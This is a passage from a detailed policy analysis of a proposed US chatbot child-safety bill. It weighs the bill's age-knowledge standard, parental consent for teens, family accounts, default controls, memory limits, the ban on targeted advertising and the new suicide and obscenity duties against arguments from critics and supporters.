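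### Would the bill force companies to check ages anyway?

Critics think the disclaimers would make little difference. They argue that a company would be liable for what it should have known about a user, that only age checks can remove this risk, and that companies would therefore check the age of every user, including adults. The Reason Foundation adds that penalties of more than $50,000 per violation would make intensive verification the safest legal option. National Taxpayers Union's *Online Safety Bills Need Work to Protect Privacy, Reduce Compliance Burdens* (2026) concedes that the bill does not mandate government ID, but predicts that companies may demand it from new users for fear of the penalties.

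The claim about liability is mostly right, but "should have known" overstates the standard. That phrase can include a duty to investigate, and section 7 rules out the most obvious investigations. A company would be responsible for the conclusion a sensible person would draw from the facts it already has. That is still a good deal more than COPPA requires of a general-audience service. Companies have grounds to call the standard vague, because reasonable people will draw different conclusions from the same conversation.

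Age checks may not be the only way to remove a company's legal risk, though CCIA says businesses "cannot reliably mitigate liability" without them. A company could also act on the evidence it already has, by believing users who say they are 15, watching for accounts that repeatedly mention school, and recording how it handles them. If the FTC then sued over a teen who had consistently lied about their age and left no other clues, section 7 would give the company a strong defense. Age checks can even add to a company's legal exposure, since each account they flag gives enforcers another fact to ask about. CCIA makes nearly the same point elsewhere in its letter, complaining that the Kids Online Safety Act would put a burden on companies that collect age data while those that don't could avoid it.

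The critics have a stronger case if they mean that checking IDs gives a company the best legal protection. With a record that a user presented a valid adult ID, a company could answer almost any accusation that it knew the user was a minor, which it couldn't do by showing that it had a policy of watching for clues. A cautious lawyer might well recommend the ID check for that reason. A small company could also find it simpler to buy checks from a vendor than to build software that interprets conversations, although CCIA says that age-check systems are expensive for small businesses too.

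Age estimation covers every user, because a system has to look at adults' accounts to decide that they are adults, but demands for documents can be much rarer. If companies follow YouTube's example, they will ask for documents only from people who object to being flagged as minors. A system that wrongly flags 2% of adults would still affect 2 million people on a service with 100 million adult users. EFF is right that a rule for minors would reduce some adults' privacy, and some companies would probably go beyond estimation. (Whether that burden on adults is constitutional is a separate question.) But there is little evidence that most adults would have to show ID, and since companies were already adopting these systems, it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to the bill.

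Section 7 also says that if a company or its contractor voluntarily collects personal data to comply, it may not use the data for any other purpose. It must delete the data once it no longer needs them to comply or, at a minimum, to prove that it complied. A company that scanned IDs to comply could not use them for advertising. The Discord contractor would have had far fewer photos to lose if it had deleted each one after deciding the appeal.

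These limits have gaps. They cover data that a company collects "for the purpose of complying with this Act", so they may not apply to an age score it produces for advertising or to satisfy a state law. A cautious company could also claim that it needs to keep the ID itself as proof, even though a record that the user passed would be enough. Section 7 also lacks the accuracy condition in the FTC's February policy. Congress could close most of these gaps by requiring companies to delete documents as soon as a check is complete and keep only the result.

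A device or another service could instead pass a user's age to the chatbot company. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), the Curtis and Schiff bill, provides for a machine-readable "age signal". A company that received one would have strong evidence of a user's age without asking for documents itself, although someone else would first have to establish that age. The signal is not among the four provisions that Curtis says the committee took from his bill.

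The Electronic Frontier Foundation would prefer that all users get the same privacy protections, so that companies don't need to know anyone's age. This approach would work for a ban on targeted advertising but not for parental consent, because a company must know which users are minors before it can ask their parents.

CCIA would delete the words about implied knowledge. This would remove much of the pressure to check ages, but companies would again benefit from not finding out which users are minors. If a girl claimed to be 18 when she signed up, the company could say it didn't know she was a child, even if she told the chatbot about seventh grade every afternoon.

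## Family accounts for children and parental consent for teens

Under the bill as introduced, once a company knows that someone is a minor, a child under 13 needs a family account and a teen needs a parent's consent. The committee text keeps both requirements, but Cruz described each in only a sentence or so in the remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published, so the details below come from the introduced text.

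### How a minor gets an account

For a known child to use the chatbot, the family must "create and maintain" a family account. Before the family creates it, the company must explain to the parent what each control does and how to manage the account. The parent can then limit the child's use and read the conversations. Because the family has to maintain the account, the child loses access if the parent closes it.

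Section 3, which contains this rule, doesn't require the company to check that the adult on the account is the child's parent, or even an adult. A ten-year-old with two email addresses could register as both parent and child. COPPA mostly makes up for this, because the bill leaves its consent requirement in force. That requirement depends on actual knowledge that a user is under 13, and a company that has just set up a child's family account would find it hard to deny having that knowledge.

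For a known teen, the procedure under section 4 has more steps:

1. The company notifies a parent directly that the teen has tried to create an account.
2. It asks the parent for verifiable consent and offers a family account at the same time.
3. If the parent refuses or never answers, the teen gets no account.
4. If the parent consents but doesn't want a family account, the teen gets an account with the safety settings fixed at their most protective level. The parent can set up a family account later and change them.

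To reach the parent, the company will in most cases have to ask the teen for the parent's email address or phone number. The notice goes out before the parent decides, so a parent who says no still learns that the teen tried.

### What counts as a parent's consent

The bill borrows COPPA's definition of verifiable parental consent. This is any reasonable effort, given the available technology, to make sure that a parent receives notice of a company's data practices and authorizes them. The FTC's COPPA rule, which the agency amended in 2025, lists methods that meet the definition. A parent can:

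- sign a form and return it by mail, fax or scan;
- use a credit card, debit card or other payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction;
- call a toll-free number or join a video call with trained staff;
- answer multiple-choice questions that a young child in the household couldn't answer;
- submit a government ID for the company to check against a database, or a photo ID for it to compare with a picture of the parent's face;
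- reply to an email or text message and then confirm in a further step, as long as the company won't disclose the child's information to others.

A company may use another method if it is reasonably designed to ensure that the person consenting is the parent.

Most of these methods show that an adult took part, but not whose parent the adult is. A card number, for example, doesn't identify the cardholder's children. EFF points out that companies will need practical ways to verify the relationship, and the bill doesn't suggest any.

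The methods are also designed for younger children. The rule requires the multiple-choice questions to be too hard for a child "age 12 or younger" in the parent's household. A 17-year-old may well know his mother's previous addresses, and he may have his own debit card and a spare email address to present as hers. The introduced text doesn't direct the FTC to develop stricter methods for teens, so the checks would be weakest for the age group the bill adds.

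Section 4 states that it does not require companies to ask a teen or parent for government ID, either to consent or to prove that they are related, but companies may still ask for it. A company could comply while accepting only an ID upload, which would leave a parent without an ID unable to consent. The Reason Foundation describes age verification as "a precondition for access" under the bill. This overstates the requirement for users, whose ages companies do not have to check, but companies do have to verify the adult who consents for a known teen.

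### The "reasonable efforts" clause

Section 4 also protects companies that a teen has fooled. It treats a company as complying with the teen rules if it meets COPPA's requirements to use reasonable efforts to notify a parent and obtain consent. If a 16-year-old uses her father's card for a small verification charge and deletes the alert from his phone, the company would probably not be liable, because it used an accepted method.

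The clause is unlikely to help a company if a parent doesn't answer its emails. Silence doesn't count as consent under COPPA, and the FTC's rule requires companies to delete the contact details they collected if a parent hasn't consented within a reasonable time.

Read literally, the clause could excuse companies from far more than the sponsors can have wanted. Because COPPA imposes no duties toward teens, a company that admits nobody under 13 could argue that it already complies with COPPA and therefore satisfies the teen rules without contacting any parents. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make most of section 4 pointless. But the clause covers the whole subsection, including the fixed protective settings and the offer of a family account, so a company that handled consent properly could claim to be excused from those as well. Congress could prevent this by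 limiting the clause to notice and consent.

### When a parent changes their mind

A parent who has consented for a teen must be able to revoke the consent. The company must then "suspend, delete, or otherwise disable" the account. The introduced text sets no deadline for this.

Only the parent who consented has this right. If a divorced father consents and the mother objects, section 4 gives her no way to close the account. It also doesn't require the company to notify her, because notice to "a parent" is enough.

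When a parent revokes consent, the company can suspend the teen's account without deleting any data. The bill's deletion rule covers only accounts that companies close when the law takes effect. If a parent revoked consent for a 15-year-old two years after that, the company could keep the teen's conversations. COPPA lets parents demand deletion, but only for children under 13.

### The day the law takes effect

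The law would take effect one year after enactment. On that date, every covered company would have to close the existing accounts of users it knew to be children without a family account or teens without a parent's consent.

Suppose an 11-year-old claimed to be 13 when she signed up, but has been telling the chatbot about being in fifth grade for months. Her account ends unless her family has set up a family account. If the company doesn't accept children under 13, her family can't set one up, and her account ends.

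The 15-year-old's father consented in November and declined a family account. She can keep her account, but the company must lock its settings at the most protective level. Section 4 describes consent that a parent gives before an account exists, and her account is already two years old. But the rule on existing accounts makes sense only if later consent counts too, so a court would almost certainly accept her father's consent.

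Suppose a 17-year-old's mother never answers the company's emails asking for consent. The bill as introduced has no grace period, so his account ends on 20 December even though he turns 18 on 10 January and can then open a new one as an adult. The company doesn't have to warn him or write to his mother, and it could close every account it knows belongs to a minor without asking anyone. A company that wanted to keep its teenage customers would presumably spend the year collecting consents.

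When the company closes an account, it must "immediately delete" all personal data that the user submitted or that it collected from the user, including data about the user that came from a parent. The bill uses COPPA's definition of personal data, which covers names, contact details and other identifiers, as well as information about a child or the child's parents that the company combines with an identifier. Conversations stored under a user's account should fit that definition. The introduced text does not mention conversations from which the company has already removed the identifiers, or models it has trained on them, so it is less clear whether the company must delete those. The company may keep the minimum information it needs to comply and a record that it closed the account.

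The user or a parent has 90 days, in this case until 18 March 2028, to request a copy of the data. The copy must come in both a form that an ordinary person can read and one that another service can import. The company can refuse if providing it isn't technically feasible or would violate a licensing agreement. The 17-year-old could recover the college essay drafts he had pasted into the chat, but he might not get the chatbot's suggestions, because the right covers only what the company collected from him or he submitted.

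A parent may request the copy without having consented to the account, so the 17-year-old's mother could ignore every email from the company and still ask for what her son had typed over the past two years. The bill gives him no way to stop her, though her right arguably ends when he turns 18. A teen who wants to keep old conversations private would have to delete them before the company closes the account, if the service allows deletion.

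### Deleting data and providing it for 90 days

CCIA says that one rule requires companies to delete data immediately while another requires them to keep it available for 90 days, and that complying with both "may prove impossible". The complaint suggests that both rules were still in the draft two days before the markup.

In the introduced text, the duty to delete data yields to the right to a copy, so the two rules don't contradict each other. The deletion rule begins "Subject to paragraph (2)", which is the right to a copy, and lawyers use "subject to" to show which rule gives way in a conflict. The company may also keep the minimum information needed to comply with the section, and it can't provide a copy without the data.

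CCIA still has reason to want clearer wording. The introduced text is unclear on whether a company should keep all the data for the full 90 days or may delete it as soon as the family has a copy. It is also unclear on whether a family can waive the waiting period to have the data deleted at once. A cautious company would move the data out of its live systems, use it only to answer requests and delete it on day 91. The bill could require this. CCIA's objection would be much stronger if the revised draft dropped the words "Subject to", but CCIA's letter doesn't quote the passage.

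CCIA also warns that companies would have to build new public-facing tools for sending out sensitive data, which could create security risks. The introduced text adds to the risk because it doesn't specify how a company should check that someone requesting a teen's data is the parent. The consent methods in section 4 don't apply to these requests. An abusive relative who knew the teen's email address and birthday might be able to get months of private conversations from a careless company.

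### Minimum ages and existing supervised accounts

Most of the main assistants are closed to children under 13, according to EFF's list. But Google gives some younger children supervised access to Gemini through Family Link, and this arrangement already resembles the bill's family account.

Under the bill, children would need a family account to use a chatbot, but companies wouldn't have to admit children. If ChatGPT kept its minimum age of 13, the family account rule would mostly require OpenAI to remove children its policy already excludes. The rule would matter more for services that admit younger children, such as Gemini, and for companies that might start admitting them.

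This also weakens EFF's claim that every covered company would have to build tools for monitoring teens. A company would have to offer a family account only when it asks a parent for consent, and an adults-only service never has to ask. A small company might find it cheaper to exclude teens than to build the parental controls. In late 2025, before the bill existed, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. If other companies did the same in response to the bill, teens would lose access even if their parents were willing to consent.

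Some companies already offer a voluntary version for teens. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a parent and teen both had to agree to link their accounts. The teen could later unlink the accounts, and the parent would get a notice. Under the bill, a teen could not have an account without a parent's agreement, and the teen's agreement would not be required.

### Should a 17-year-old need permission?

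EFF objects that the CHATBOT Act would apply COPPA's parental consent procedure to high school students who use chatbots for research, writing and coding. Congress wrote COPPA to stop young children from giving websites detailed personal information without their parents' approval. A 17-year-old doesn't need government-mandated parental permission to borrow a library book, search Google or read a newspaper online, and EFF sees no reason to require it when the teen asks an AI assistant for the same information. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers get access to AI.

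The sponsors don't seem to have answered the point about older teens directly, beyond their general case for parental control. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the introduced text, *CHATBOT Act*, adds that chatbots have allegedly encouraged self-harm and emotional dependency, and may weaken children's memory and their ability to tell human relationships from artificial ones. It doesn't name the research behind the last two concerns or say whether they apply as much at 17 as at 9.

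EFF's comparison with a library book leaves out what worries the sponsors, which is that a chatbot can remember what a user confided last week and send notifications asking them to come back. The comparison works better for a student who asks an assistant to explain the French Revolution than for one who talks to a companion chatbot every night, but the bill requires the same consent for both.

As introduced, the bill requires family accounts for children under 13 and makes them optional for teens, so parents of teens can consent without agreeing to monitor anything. The rules are the same from 13 to 17. Congress could instead require consent only up to 15, for example, and let 16- and 17-year-olds open accounts with the protective settings already in place.

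The main reason to doubt that consent is needed for older teens is that the bill could impose the protective settings without asking parents. The consent rule also warns parents and lets them refuse. Being able to refuse could matter a great deal for a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm, but it would add little for most 17-year-olds who want help with calculus. Some of those 17-year-olds would lose access because a parent never opened an email asking for consent.

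### Teens whose parents can't or won't take part

The bill as introduced makes no exception for a teen without a parent who is able and willing to consent. Its definition of "parent" includes a legal guardian, so a grandmother with guardianship could consent for her grandson. A grandmother who is raising him informally lacks that legal authority. She could probably still get through the consent process, but only because the company's check, such as a card payment or phone call, wouldn't reveal this.

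Because the bill defines a teen by age alone, a 17-year-old whom a court has emancipated would still need permission from a parent who no longer has legal authority over her. A foster child might not know whether to give the company the foster parent's address or the caseworker's.

Other parents would be willing to consent but unable to finish the process. They may not have a bank card, or may not read English well enough to follow the instructions. Parents without legal immigration status may be afraid to upload an ID. COPPA's list includes methods that would suit many of these parents, such as a phone call, but companies don't have to offer more than one method. The bill could require them to offer at least one that needs neither a card nor an ID.

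An easier form doesn't help teens with hostile parents. A teen who wants to ask a chatbot about violence at home would first have to give the company contact details for a parent, who may be the violent one. The company would then tell that parent about the attempt to open an account. This gives the teen good reason to give up, lie about her age, or use a chatbot without an account and therefore without the protective settings.

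Under the introduced text, schools can't consent for parents who don't respond, even when a teacher assigns work with a covered chatbot. FTC guidance has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf under COPPA when a service is used only for education, but it is doubtful that the bill's reference to COPPA extends this to teens. The superintendents' association AASA told senators that companies should give schools the same ability as parents to set privacy and safety protections at school. That would cover settings but wouldn't clearly let a school approve an account.

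If Congress made an exception for teens who said it wasn't safe to ask a parent, any teen who expected a refusal could say the same. Congress could instead let a school counselor or doctor consent, though a teen might be as reluctant to explain her situation to a counselor as to anyone else. It could also drop the consent requirement for older teens and keep the fixed settings, which would avoid the problem for them but not for 14-year-olds.

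It would be hard to tell afterward how many teens the consent rule had shut out. The introduced text would require the Government Accountability Office to report on the law's effectiveness and on how many parents adopt family accounts, but it doesn't specifically require a count of teens who asked for an account and never got an answer from a parent.

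## Parental controls, default settings and advertising limits

Under section 5 of the bill as introduced, a parent who opens a family account gets nine controls over the chatbot, each of which starts at its strictest setting. The last column of the table shows what applies to a teen whose parent consents to an ordinary account but declines a family account.

| Control | What it responds to | Strictest setting | Teen with consent only |
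|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Long sessions | The shortest limit on offer, possibly zero | Fixed at the strictest setting |
| Rewards | Badges and other prizes for frequent use | Off | Fixed off |
| Notifications | Alerts that draw a user back | Off | Fixed off |
| Payments | Spending inside the chat | Blocked | Fixed as blocked |
| Unprompted messages | Chatbots that start conversations | Off | Fixed off |
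| AI label | Users who treat the chatbot as a person | On, as often as possible | Fixed on |
| Memory limit | Attachment, and safeguards that weaken over time | The strictest preset | No limit required |
| Conversation records | Parents who don't know what their child discusses | Full access | No access required |
| Evasion alerts | Minors who get around the controls | On | No alerts required |

### What the controls cover

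The rewards control covers prizes for how often or how long a minor uses the chatbot, or for "activity". A parent could use it to remove a badge for chatting 30 days in a row, but also one for finishing ten algebra problems. The payments control applies to transactions available while the minor is using the chatbot. It would stop a teen from buying virtual gifts for a companion character, but probably wouldn't stop his mother from buying him a subscription on the company's website.

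The parental control on unprompted messages covers any output that doesn't respond to a user's input. A parent could use it to stop a companion app from telling a user who has been silent for two days that it misses him. If a student asks at 4 p.m. for a quiz at 7 p.m., the quiz is arguably a response to her request and so not covered. The control also doesn't cover a question at the end of an ordinary reply, such as an offer to keep talking, which may prolong a conversation just as well as an unprompted message.

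The label has to tell the user that the chatbot is AI and not a natural person, and that AI generates its output. It stays on the screen until the user dismisses it or leaves. In the introduced text, a parent decides whether the label appears and how often. Senator John Curtis's office says the committee text includes regular reminders. Companies would have to show these, and a parent could presumably no longer switch them off.

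Nothing on the list directly changes what the chatbot talks about or how it talks. The first item is a general power to "determine the privacy and account settings", so a parent would control a filter for romantic role-play if the company had one, but the introduced text doesn't require the company to build one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, wants Congress to require a "non-personified" default for chatbots, which would more directly change how they talk.

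The evasion alerts cover attempts to get around the first six controls in the table. Trying to chat after the time limit would count. Opening a second account with a false birth date might also count, but the company can send an alert only if it links that account to the first. A teen who moves to a rival chatbot won't trigger an alert.

### Is the most protective time limit zero?

Each control must default to the option with "the most protective level of control" over a minor's use of the chatbot. This is easy to apply to payments, which a company can block, but much harder to apply to time, because the introduced text gives no number of minutes. Under a literal reading, the most protective limit is zero minutes, because a chatbot can't harm a child who can't use it.

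A court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave a teen with consent only with an account locked at zero minutes and make most of section 4 pointless.

The word "option" suggests a more workable reading, in which the default is the strictest choice that the company offers. A company that let parents choose a daily limit of 30 minutes, one hour or two hours would start every minor at 30 minutes. A company whose shortest limit was eight hours would start them at eight hours, which would barely restrict their use on a school day. A company that let parents choose any limit from zero to 24 hours would have the most trouble complying, even though it gave parents the most freedom, because its default would have to be zero.

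The FTC could object that the eight-hour menu barely lets a parent limit anything, but it would have no figure to enforce, and the introduced text doesn't direct it to choose one. The text also doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to a day or a session. A 30-minute session limit would do little if the teen could start a new session immediately.

Ambrose praises the bill for letting parents set time limits, but advises policymakers not to regulate time limits themselves. The bill partly does regulate them. Parents can change the limit in a family account, but a teen without one must accept a default that the bill doesn't specify in minutes. If the default were 30 minutes, a 17-year-old who needed two hours for a college essay could lose access before finishing. Congress could avoid this by naming a default in minutes, or by applying the "most protective" rule only to controls that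 are either on or off.

### Two 15-year-olds

Suppose Ana and Ben are both 15 and use the same chatbot. Ana's father has opened a family account, while Ben's mother has consented only to an ordinary account. The first six controls are identical for both teenagers on the first day.

After that, Ana's father can give her 90 minutes on school nights and turn her notifications back on, but Ben's settings stay locked. The Reason Foundation criticizes the bill for locking default settings at their most restrictive levels, which is accurate for Ben's settings but not for Ana's.

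Ana's father can also read all her conversations, and he gets an alert if she tries to evade a control. Ben's mother gets neither. (According to Cruz, the committee text's alerts to parents about suicide risk likewise depend on a family account.)

The bill limits chatbot memory for Ana but not for Ben, which is hard to explain. Ana's limit starts at the strictest preset. Only the first six settings are fixed for Ben, and memory isn't one of them, so his chatbot can store everything he tells it for as long as the company chooses. If the sponsors are right that long memory makes chatbots less safe, Ben needs a limit at least as much as Ana does, since nobody is watching his conversations. The sponsors may have left memory out because a locked limit would make the chatbot much less useful, but they haven't said so publicly.

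A minor who wants more time with a chatbot than the limit allows needs a parent to open a family account, which also gives the parent access to the minor's conversations. The bill as introduced doesn't require companies to offer an account that lets a parent change the time limit without being able to read the chats. The parent can choose not to read them, but the minor has to trust the parent not to. No provision expressly requires the company to tell the minor that the parent has this access.

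The Senate Commerce Committee may have changed some of this. In remarks the committee published, Cruz said the bill would put the most protective design settings on teen accounts "by default". Users can normally change a default, so the committee text may let Ben adjust his own settings. But Cruz may just have been summarizing the old rule briefly.

### Why chatbot memory matters

A chatbot uses the conversation so far to write each reply, and many chatbots also save facts about a user for later conversations. The memory control covers both the conversation and the saved facts, because it applies to "any memory" that the chatbot uses to generate outputs. A parent can set the limit as a number of inputs or a period of time, after which the company must delete the older material from that memory.

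The sponsors want the limit mainly because of the risk of what the Senate Commerce Committee calls "chatbot drift" in long conversations. One likely cause is that the company's instructions stay the same length while the conversation keeps growing. After several hundred messages of dark role-play with a teen, a chatbot is likely to continue in the same style. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The committee's summary doesn't cite a study of how quickly this happens.

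Memory can also make a chatbot feel more like a friend. LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that Cruz and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, debated a 30-day limit on memory in Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act at the markup. Markey argued that long, highly personalized interactions can deepen a child's emotional attachment and weaken safeguards. Cruz replied that long-term memory can make chatbots more useful and that parents should be able to choose how long it lasts. The same disagreement applies to the CHATBOT Act.

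Tutoring illustrates Cruz's point. A chatbot that retains a student's last three tests can return to the kind of problem she keeps getting wrong. With a limit of 20 inputs, it would lose the essay question she pasted at the start before she had finished the essay. With a limit of one, it couldn't follow a request to shorten its last answer, because it would no longer have her original question. These problems would be common, since 54% of US teens in a Pew Research Center survey (2026) said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 57% to search for information.

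Limiting a chatbot's memory can also be dangerous. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, and on Thursday asks a question about medicine that would be innocent from most people, his earlier message is a reason to respond differently. Under a strict memory limit, the chatbot would lose that information unless the company kept a separate safety flag that the limit didn't cover.

The bill requires companies to offer parents several preset memory limits that balance protection against the chatbot's effectiveness. The strictest preset is the default, but the company designs the presets, so even the strictest could be fairly permissive. The committee's summary of the introduced text claims that time and memory limits would work "without impacting chatbot functionality", but the bill's balancing requirement implies that memory limits can make a chatbot less effective.

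### Conversation records and monitoring

The memory limit requires the company to delete old messages from the memory that the chatbot uses, but the company must also give a parent in a family account "a full record of the conversations and activity". It can do both by moving the messages to an archive that the parent can open but the chatbot can't use. The limit therefore restricts the chatbot's behavior but does little for the minor's privacy.

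The company must also provide features that help the parent "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what is in the record. A teen who sends 40 messages a day and gets 40 replies will add more than 29,000 messages to the record in a year, and few parents would read them all. Companies would probably offer search, warnings about certain topics and AI-generated summaries. Such tools make mistakes. For example, a summary could describe a teen's short story about a runaway as a plan to run away.

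EFF objects that these archives would attract hackers, identity thieves and people involved in lawsuits, and that the bill doesn't address the risk. In a custody dispute, for example, a father could download his daughter's conversations about her mother and try to use them in court. The bill as introduced doesn't restrict what a parent may do with the archive.

Mullin's EFF article calls the record permanent. The bill as introduced doesn't use that word, but it sets no date after which the company may delete the record. Many chatbots already save conversation histories, so some of the risk exists without the bill. The bill would give a second person access, and it might prevent a teen from deleting a conversation, since the record would then no longer be full.

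The FTC can already act against companies with careless security, which slightly weakens EFF's objection. Still, the bill could reduce the danger with simple limits, such as letting companies delete records after 90 days or give parents summaries and warnings instead of transcripts once a teen turns 16.

Sponsors and supporters think parents need to see more than they do now. A survey reported in CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* found that 64% of US teens used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teen did. If both figures are right, at least a fifth of teen users have a parent who doesn't know they use one or wouldn't say so. The consent rule alone would tell many of these parents about the use. The survey doesn't show whether they also need transcripts.

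### The ban on targeted advertising

Section 6 of the introduced text bars companies from using a known minor's personal data for targeted advertising. The definition covers advertising "or any other effort to market a product or service" that relies on personal data collected from the minor, so it would include a chatbot that used a lonely teen's conversations to persuade him to buy a premium companion. Neither the minor nor a parent can waive the ban.

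There are several exceptions. A company may still:

- show an ad in response to the user's most recent prompt;
- show a contextual ad, which depends on the content of the site or app and doesn't vary with the user's personal data;
- use personal data solely to measure or report how ads or other content perform;
- choose an age-appropriate ad for a young audience, if the only personal information it uses is the user's age.

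If a 15-year-old asks which running shoes suit flat feet, the company can show her an ad for running shoes. If she asks about French verbs the next day, it can't use the earlier conversation to show her the shoes again. It could advertise a French course to anyone who asks about French verbs, or an exam guide to every 15-year-old on the service.

The exception for the latest prompt is the most troubling, because a prompt to a chatbot can be much more personal than a search for shoes. If a girl writes that she hates how her skin looks, section 6 would allow the company to respond with an ad for acne cream. The company couldn't use the same remark an hour later, when she might be less upset. Congress could exclude prompts about health, appearance or emotional distress from the exception, but companies would then have to decide which prompts those are.

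CCIA wants the definition to exclude ads based on first-party data, meaning data that a company collects from its own users. This would remove most of the ban, because conversations on a chatbot company's own service are the data it is best placed to exploit. CCIA's request suggests that the ban was still in the draft two days before the markup, although neither Cruz's remarks nor the committee's August release on the bill mentions it. Ambrose opposes all bans on targeted advertising, while Markey's bill would prohibit advertising to minors on chatbots.

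### What companies already offer

OpenAI's voluntary parental controls for ChatGPT overlap with the bill but are designed differently. According to Stylus, a trend research company, linking a parent's account to a teen's turned on filters for graphic, sexual, romantic and violent content, and for material about extreme beauty ideals. Parents could also turn off voice conversations and image generation, and set quiet hours when the teen couldn't use the account.

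None of the controls required by section 5 does what the content filters do. Quiet hours also differ from the bill's time limit. They can stop a teen from chatting at 2 a.m., which a daily cap of one hour would not, but they don't limit total use. A parent worried about sleep would probably prefer quiet hours.

The larger difference is in privacy. At launch, OpenAI didn't let parents read a teen's conversations, though it said it might notify them if it detected signs of serious danger. The bill as introduced would require every family account to offer parents the full record. OpenAI could keep its more private arrangement only for teens without a family account, and their parents couldn't change the six fixed settings.

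A company can withdraw voluntary controls, a teen can opt out of them, and they help only the families that find them. The bill's fixed settings would protect an account holder known to be a teen even if the parent did nothing after consenting.

### Evidence on dependence

The case for these controls rests more on lawsuits and plausible mechanisms than on measured effects. Tech Policy Press describes the Senate's chatbot bills as attempts to respond to specific failures alleged in lawsuits. A lawsuit can show how a product might have harmed one child, but not how often such harm occurs or whether turning off notifications would have prevented it.

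Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that chatbot companionship could become a vicious cycle in which a lonely teenager turns to a chatbot, picks up habits that don't work with people, becomes lonelier and uses the chatbot more. The group draws on a 2025 paper by Kim, Xie and Yang, which found that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

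That finding supports only the first step in the cycle. It is a correlation between adolescents' vulnerability and what they like, so it doesn't show that chatbots made them vulnerable. Teens who are already anxious may prefer warm answers. Liking a chatbot's style also isn't the same as depending on it. If the finding holds up, it is a better argument for changing how chatbots talk than for removing badges.

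Pew found that 47% of teens had used chatbots for fun or entertainment, fewer than had used them for schoolwork or information, and that more teens expected AI to affect them positively than negatively. These figures don't measure dependence, and a teen who is content with a chatbot can still be dependent on it. But they do suggest that strict defaults would mostly apply to ordinary use.

To test whether a feature causes harm, researchers could randomly assign willing families to a chatbot with or without that feature, then compare how long the minors chatted and how lonely they felt. Comparing heavy and light users isn't enough, because loneliness could cause heavy use as easily as result from it.

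### Do parents use controls, and do they work?

Surveys suggest that many parents would not use optional controls. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found that families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls for every type of device. Nine in ten children said they felt able to tell their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. But the children who can't talk to their parents are probably among those who most need protection, and they may not admit it in a survey.

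The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls*, a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes existing tools as underused, hard to navigate, often ineffective and split among too many services. The CHATBOT Act would require similar controls on every covered chatbot, but it would not require a single place to manage them. A parent whose daughter used three chatbots could end up with three family accounts.

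Axios' *AI is changing childhood. The guardrails aren't ready* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 83% of parents said schools hadn't addressed generative AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,458 US parents of 13- to 17-year-olds whether they ever talked with their teen about chatbots. Neither survey tested whether parental controls reduced harm.

Low use of optional tools is the best argument for protective defaults, because defaults work even if parents do nothing. But parents may loosen them as soon as a child complains. EFF cites studies finding that most children who are under the minimum age for social media but have accounts opened them with a parent's consent. Parents who allowed this might be just as willing to relax a time limit.

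It would also be hard to tell whether controls work by comparing families that use them with families that don't. Attentive parents may be more likely to turn controls on, which would make the controls look effective even if they did nothing. Other parents turn them on because a child is already in trouble, which would make the controls look harmful.

### Would fixed designs block better tools?

CCIA argues that the bill should set goals and let companies decide how to meet them, rather than prescribe particular settings. It says prescribed settings could interfere with useful features and make it harder for companies to design effective safety tools. CCIA prefers voluntary tools suited to the risks of each service.

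This argument is unconvincing for most of the list. A company could add content filters, quiet hours or any other protection to those in section 5, and probably no safety tool depends on badges. CCIA also warns that the bills could restrict personalized recommendations on music and news services. The introduced text wouldn't cover those services. Even if the committee removed the primary-function condition, the controls on a music app would apply only to its chatbot.

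CCIA has a stronger argument about unprompted messages. Suppose a company found that teens who had mentioned self-harm benefited from a short check-in message the next day. The default would block that message in every new family account. For a teen who has consent but no family account, nobody could turn such messages back on without opening one. Congress could solve this by exempting safety messages from the control.

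The bill would require companies to offer parents transcripts of their teens' chatbot conversations. Some teens will say less to a chatbot if they know a parent can read the conversation, and others will move to a service that doesn't know their age. A system that warned parents of danger but kept other conversations private might protect those teens better. The bill would allow a company to build such warnings, but the company would still have to offer the transcripts.

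Supporters see the fixed list as a minimum that companies can't negotiate away. In one of the supporters' statements collected by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Ashlie Bryant, chief executive of the anti-trafficking group 3Strands Global Foundation, praised the protections that are on by default and the limits on time and memory. She also offered to work with technology companies on building safety into their products. The case for a minimum is strongest for companies that profit from long conversations, since they have the least reason to offer these controls voluntarily.

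### The studies the bill orders

The bill as introduced would order two studies that could answer some of these questions. The National Science Foundation would study how chatbots affect minors' mental health and relationships, as well as how often chatbots flatter or agree with minors excessively and what part design features play in this. Researchers could use surveys and, where feasible, experiments.

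The foundation has two years after enactment to conduct or commission this study, but must report the findings within one year of enactment. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the findings would be due in December 2027, a year before the deadline for the study. An experiment that followed children for a school year would be difficult to finish before the findings were due.

The Government Accountability Office's report would come later and deal more closely with the controls. It would cover how well family accounts work and how many inputs or how much time it takes for a chatbot to depart from its intended behavior, which the office would use to recommend memory limits. The report would be due two years after the law takes effect, or December 2029 on the same timetable, so companies would have to choose their first presets about two years before seeing the recommendations.

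The office must consult parents, companies, academics and several other groups while preparing the report, but the list does not include children and teens who use the chatbots.

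## Duties on suicide and obscene content

The bill as introduced doesn't restrict what a chatbot may tell a minor about sex or suicide. The committee text adds duties on obscene material, suicide, crisis referral and alerts to parents. The bill's sponsors describe these duties inconsistently, and some of the differences could change the outcome of a case.

### What counts as obscene

In US law, "obscene" is much narrower than "sexually explicit". Under the test that the Supreme Court set in *Miller v. California* in 1973, material is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

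- An average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, meaning roughly a shameful or morbid one.
- The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

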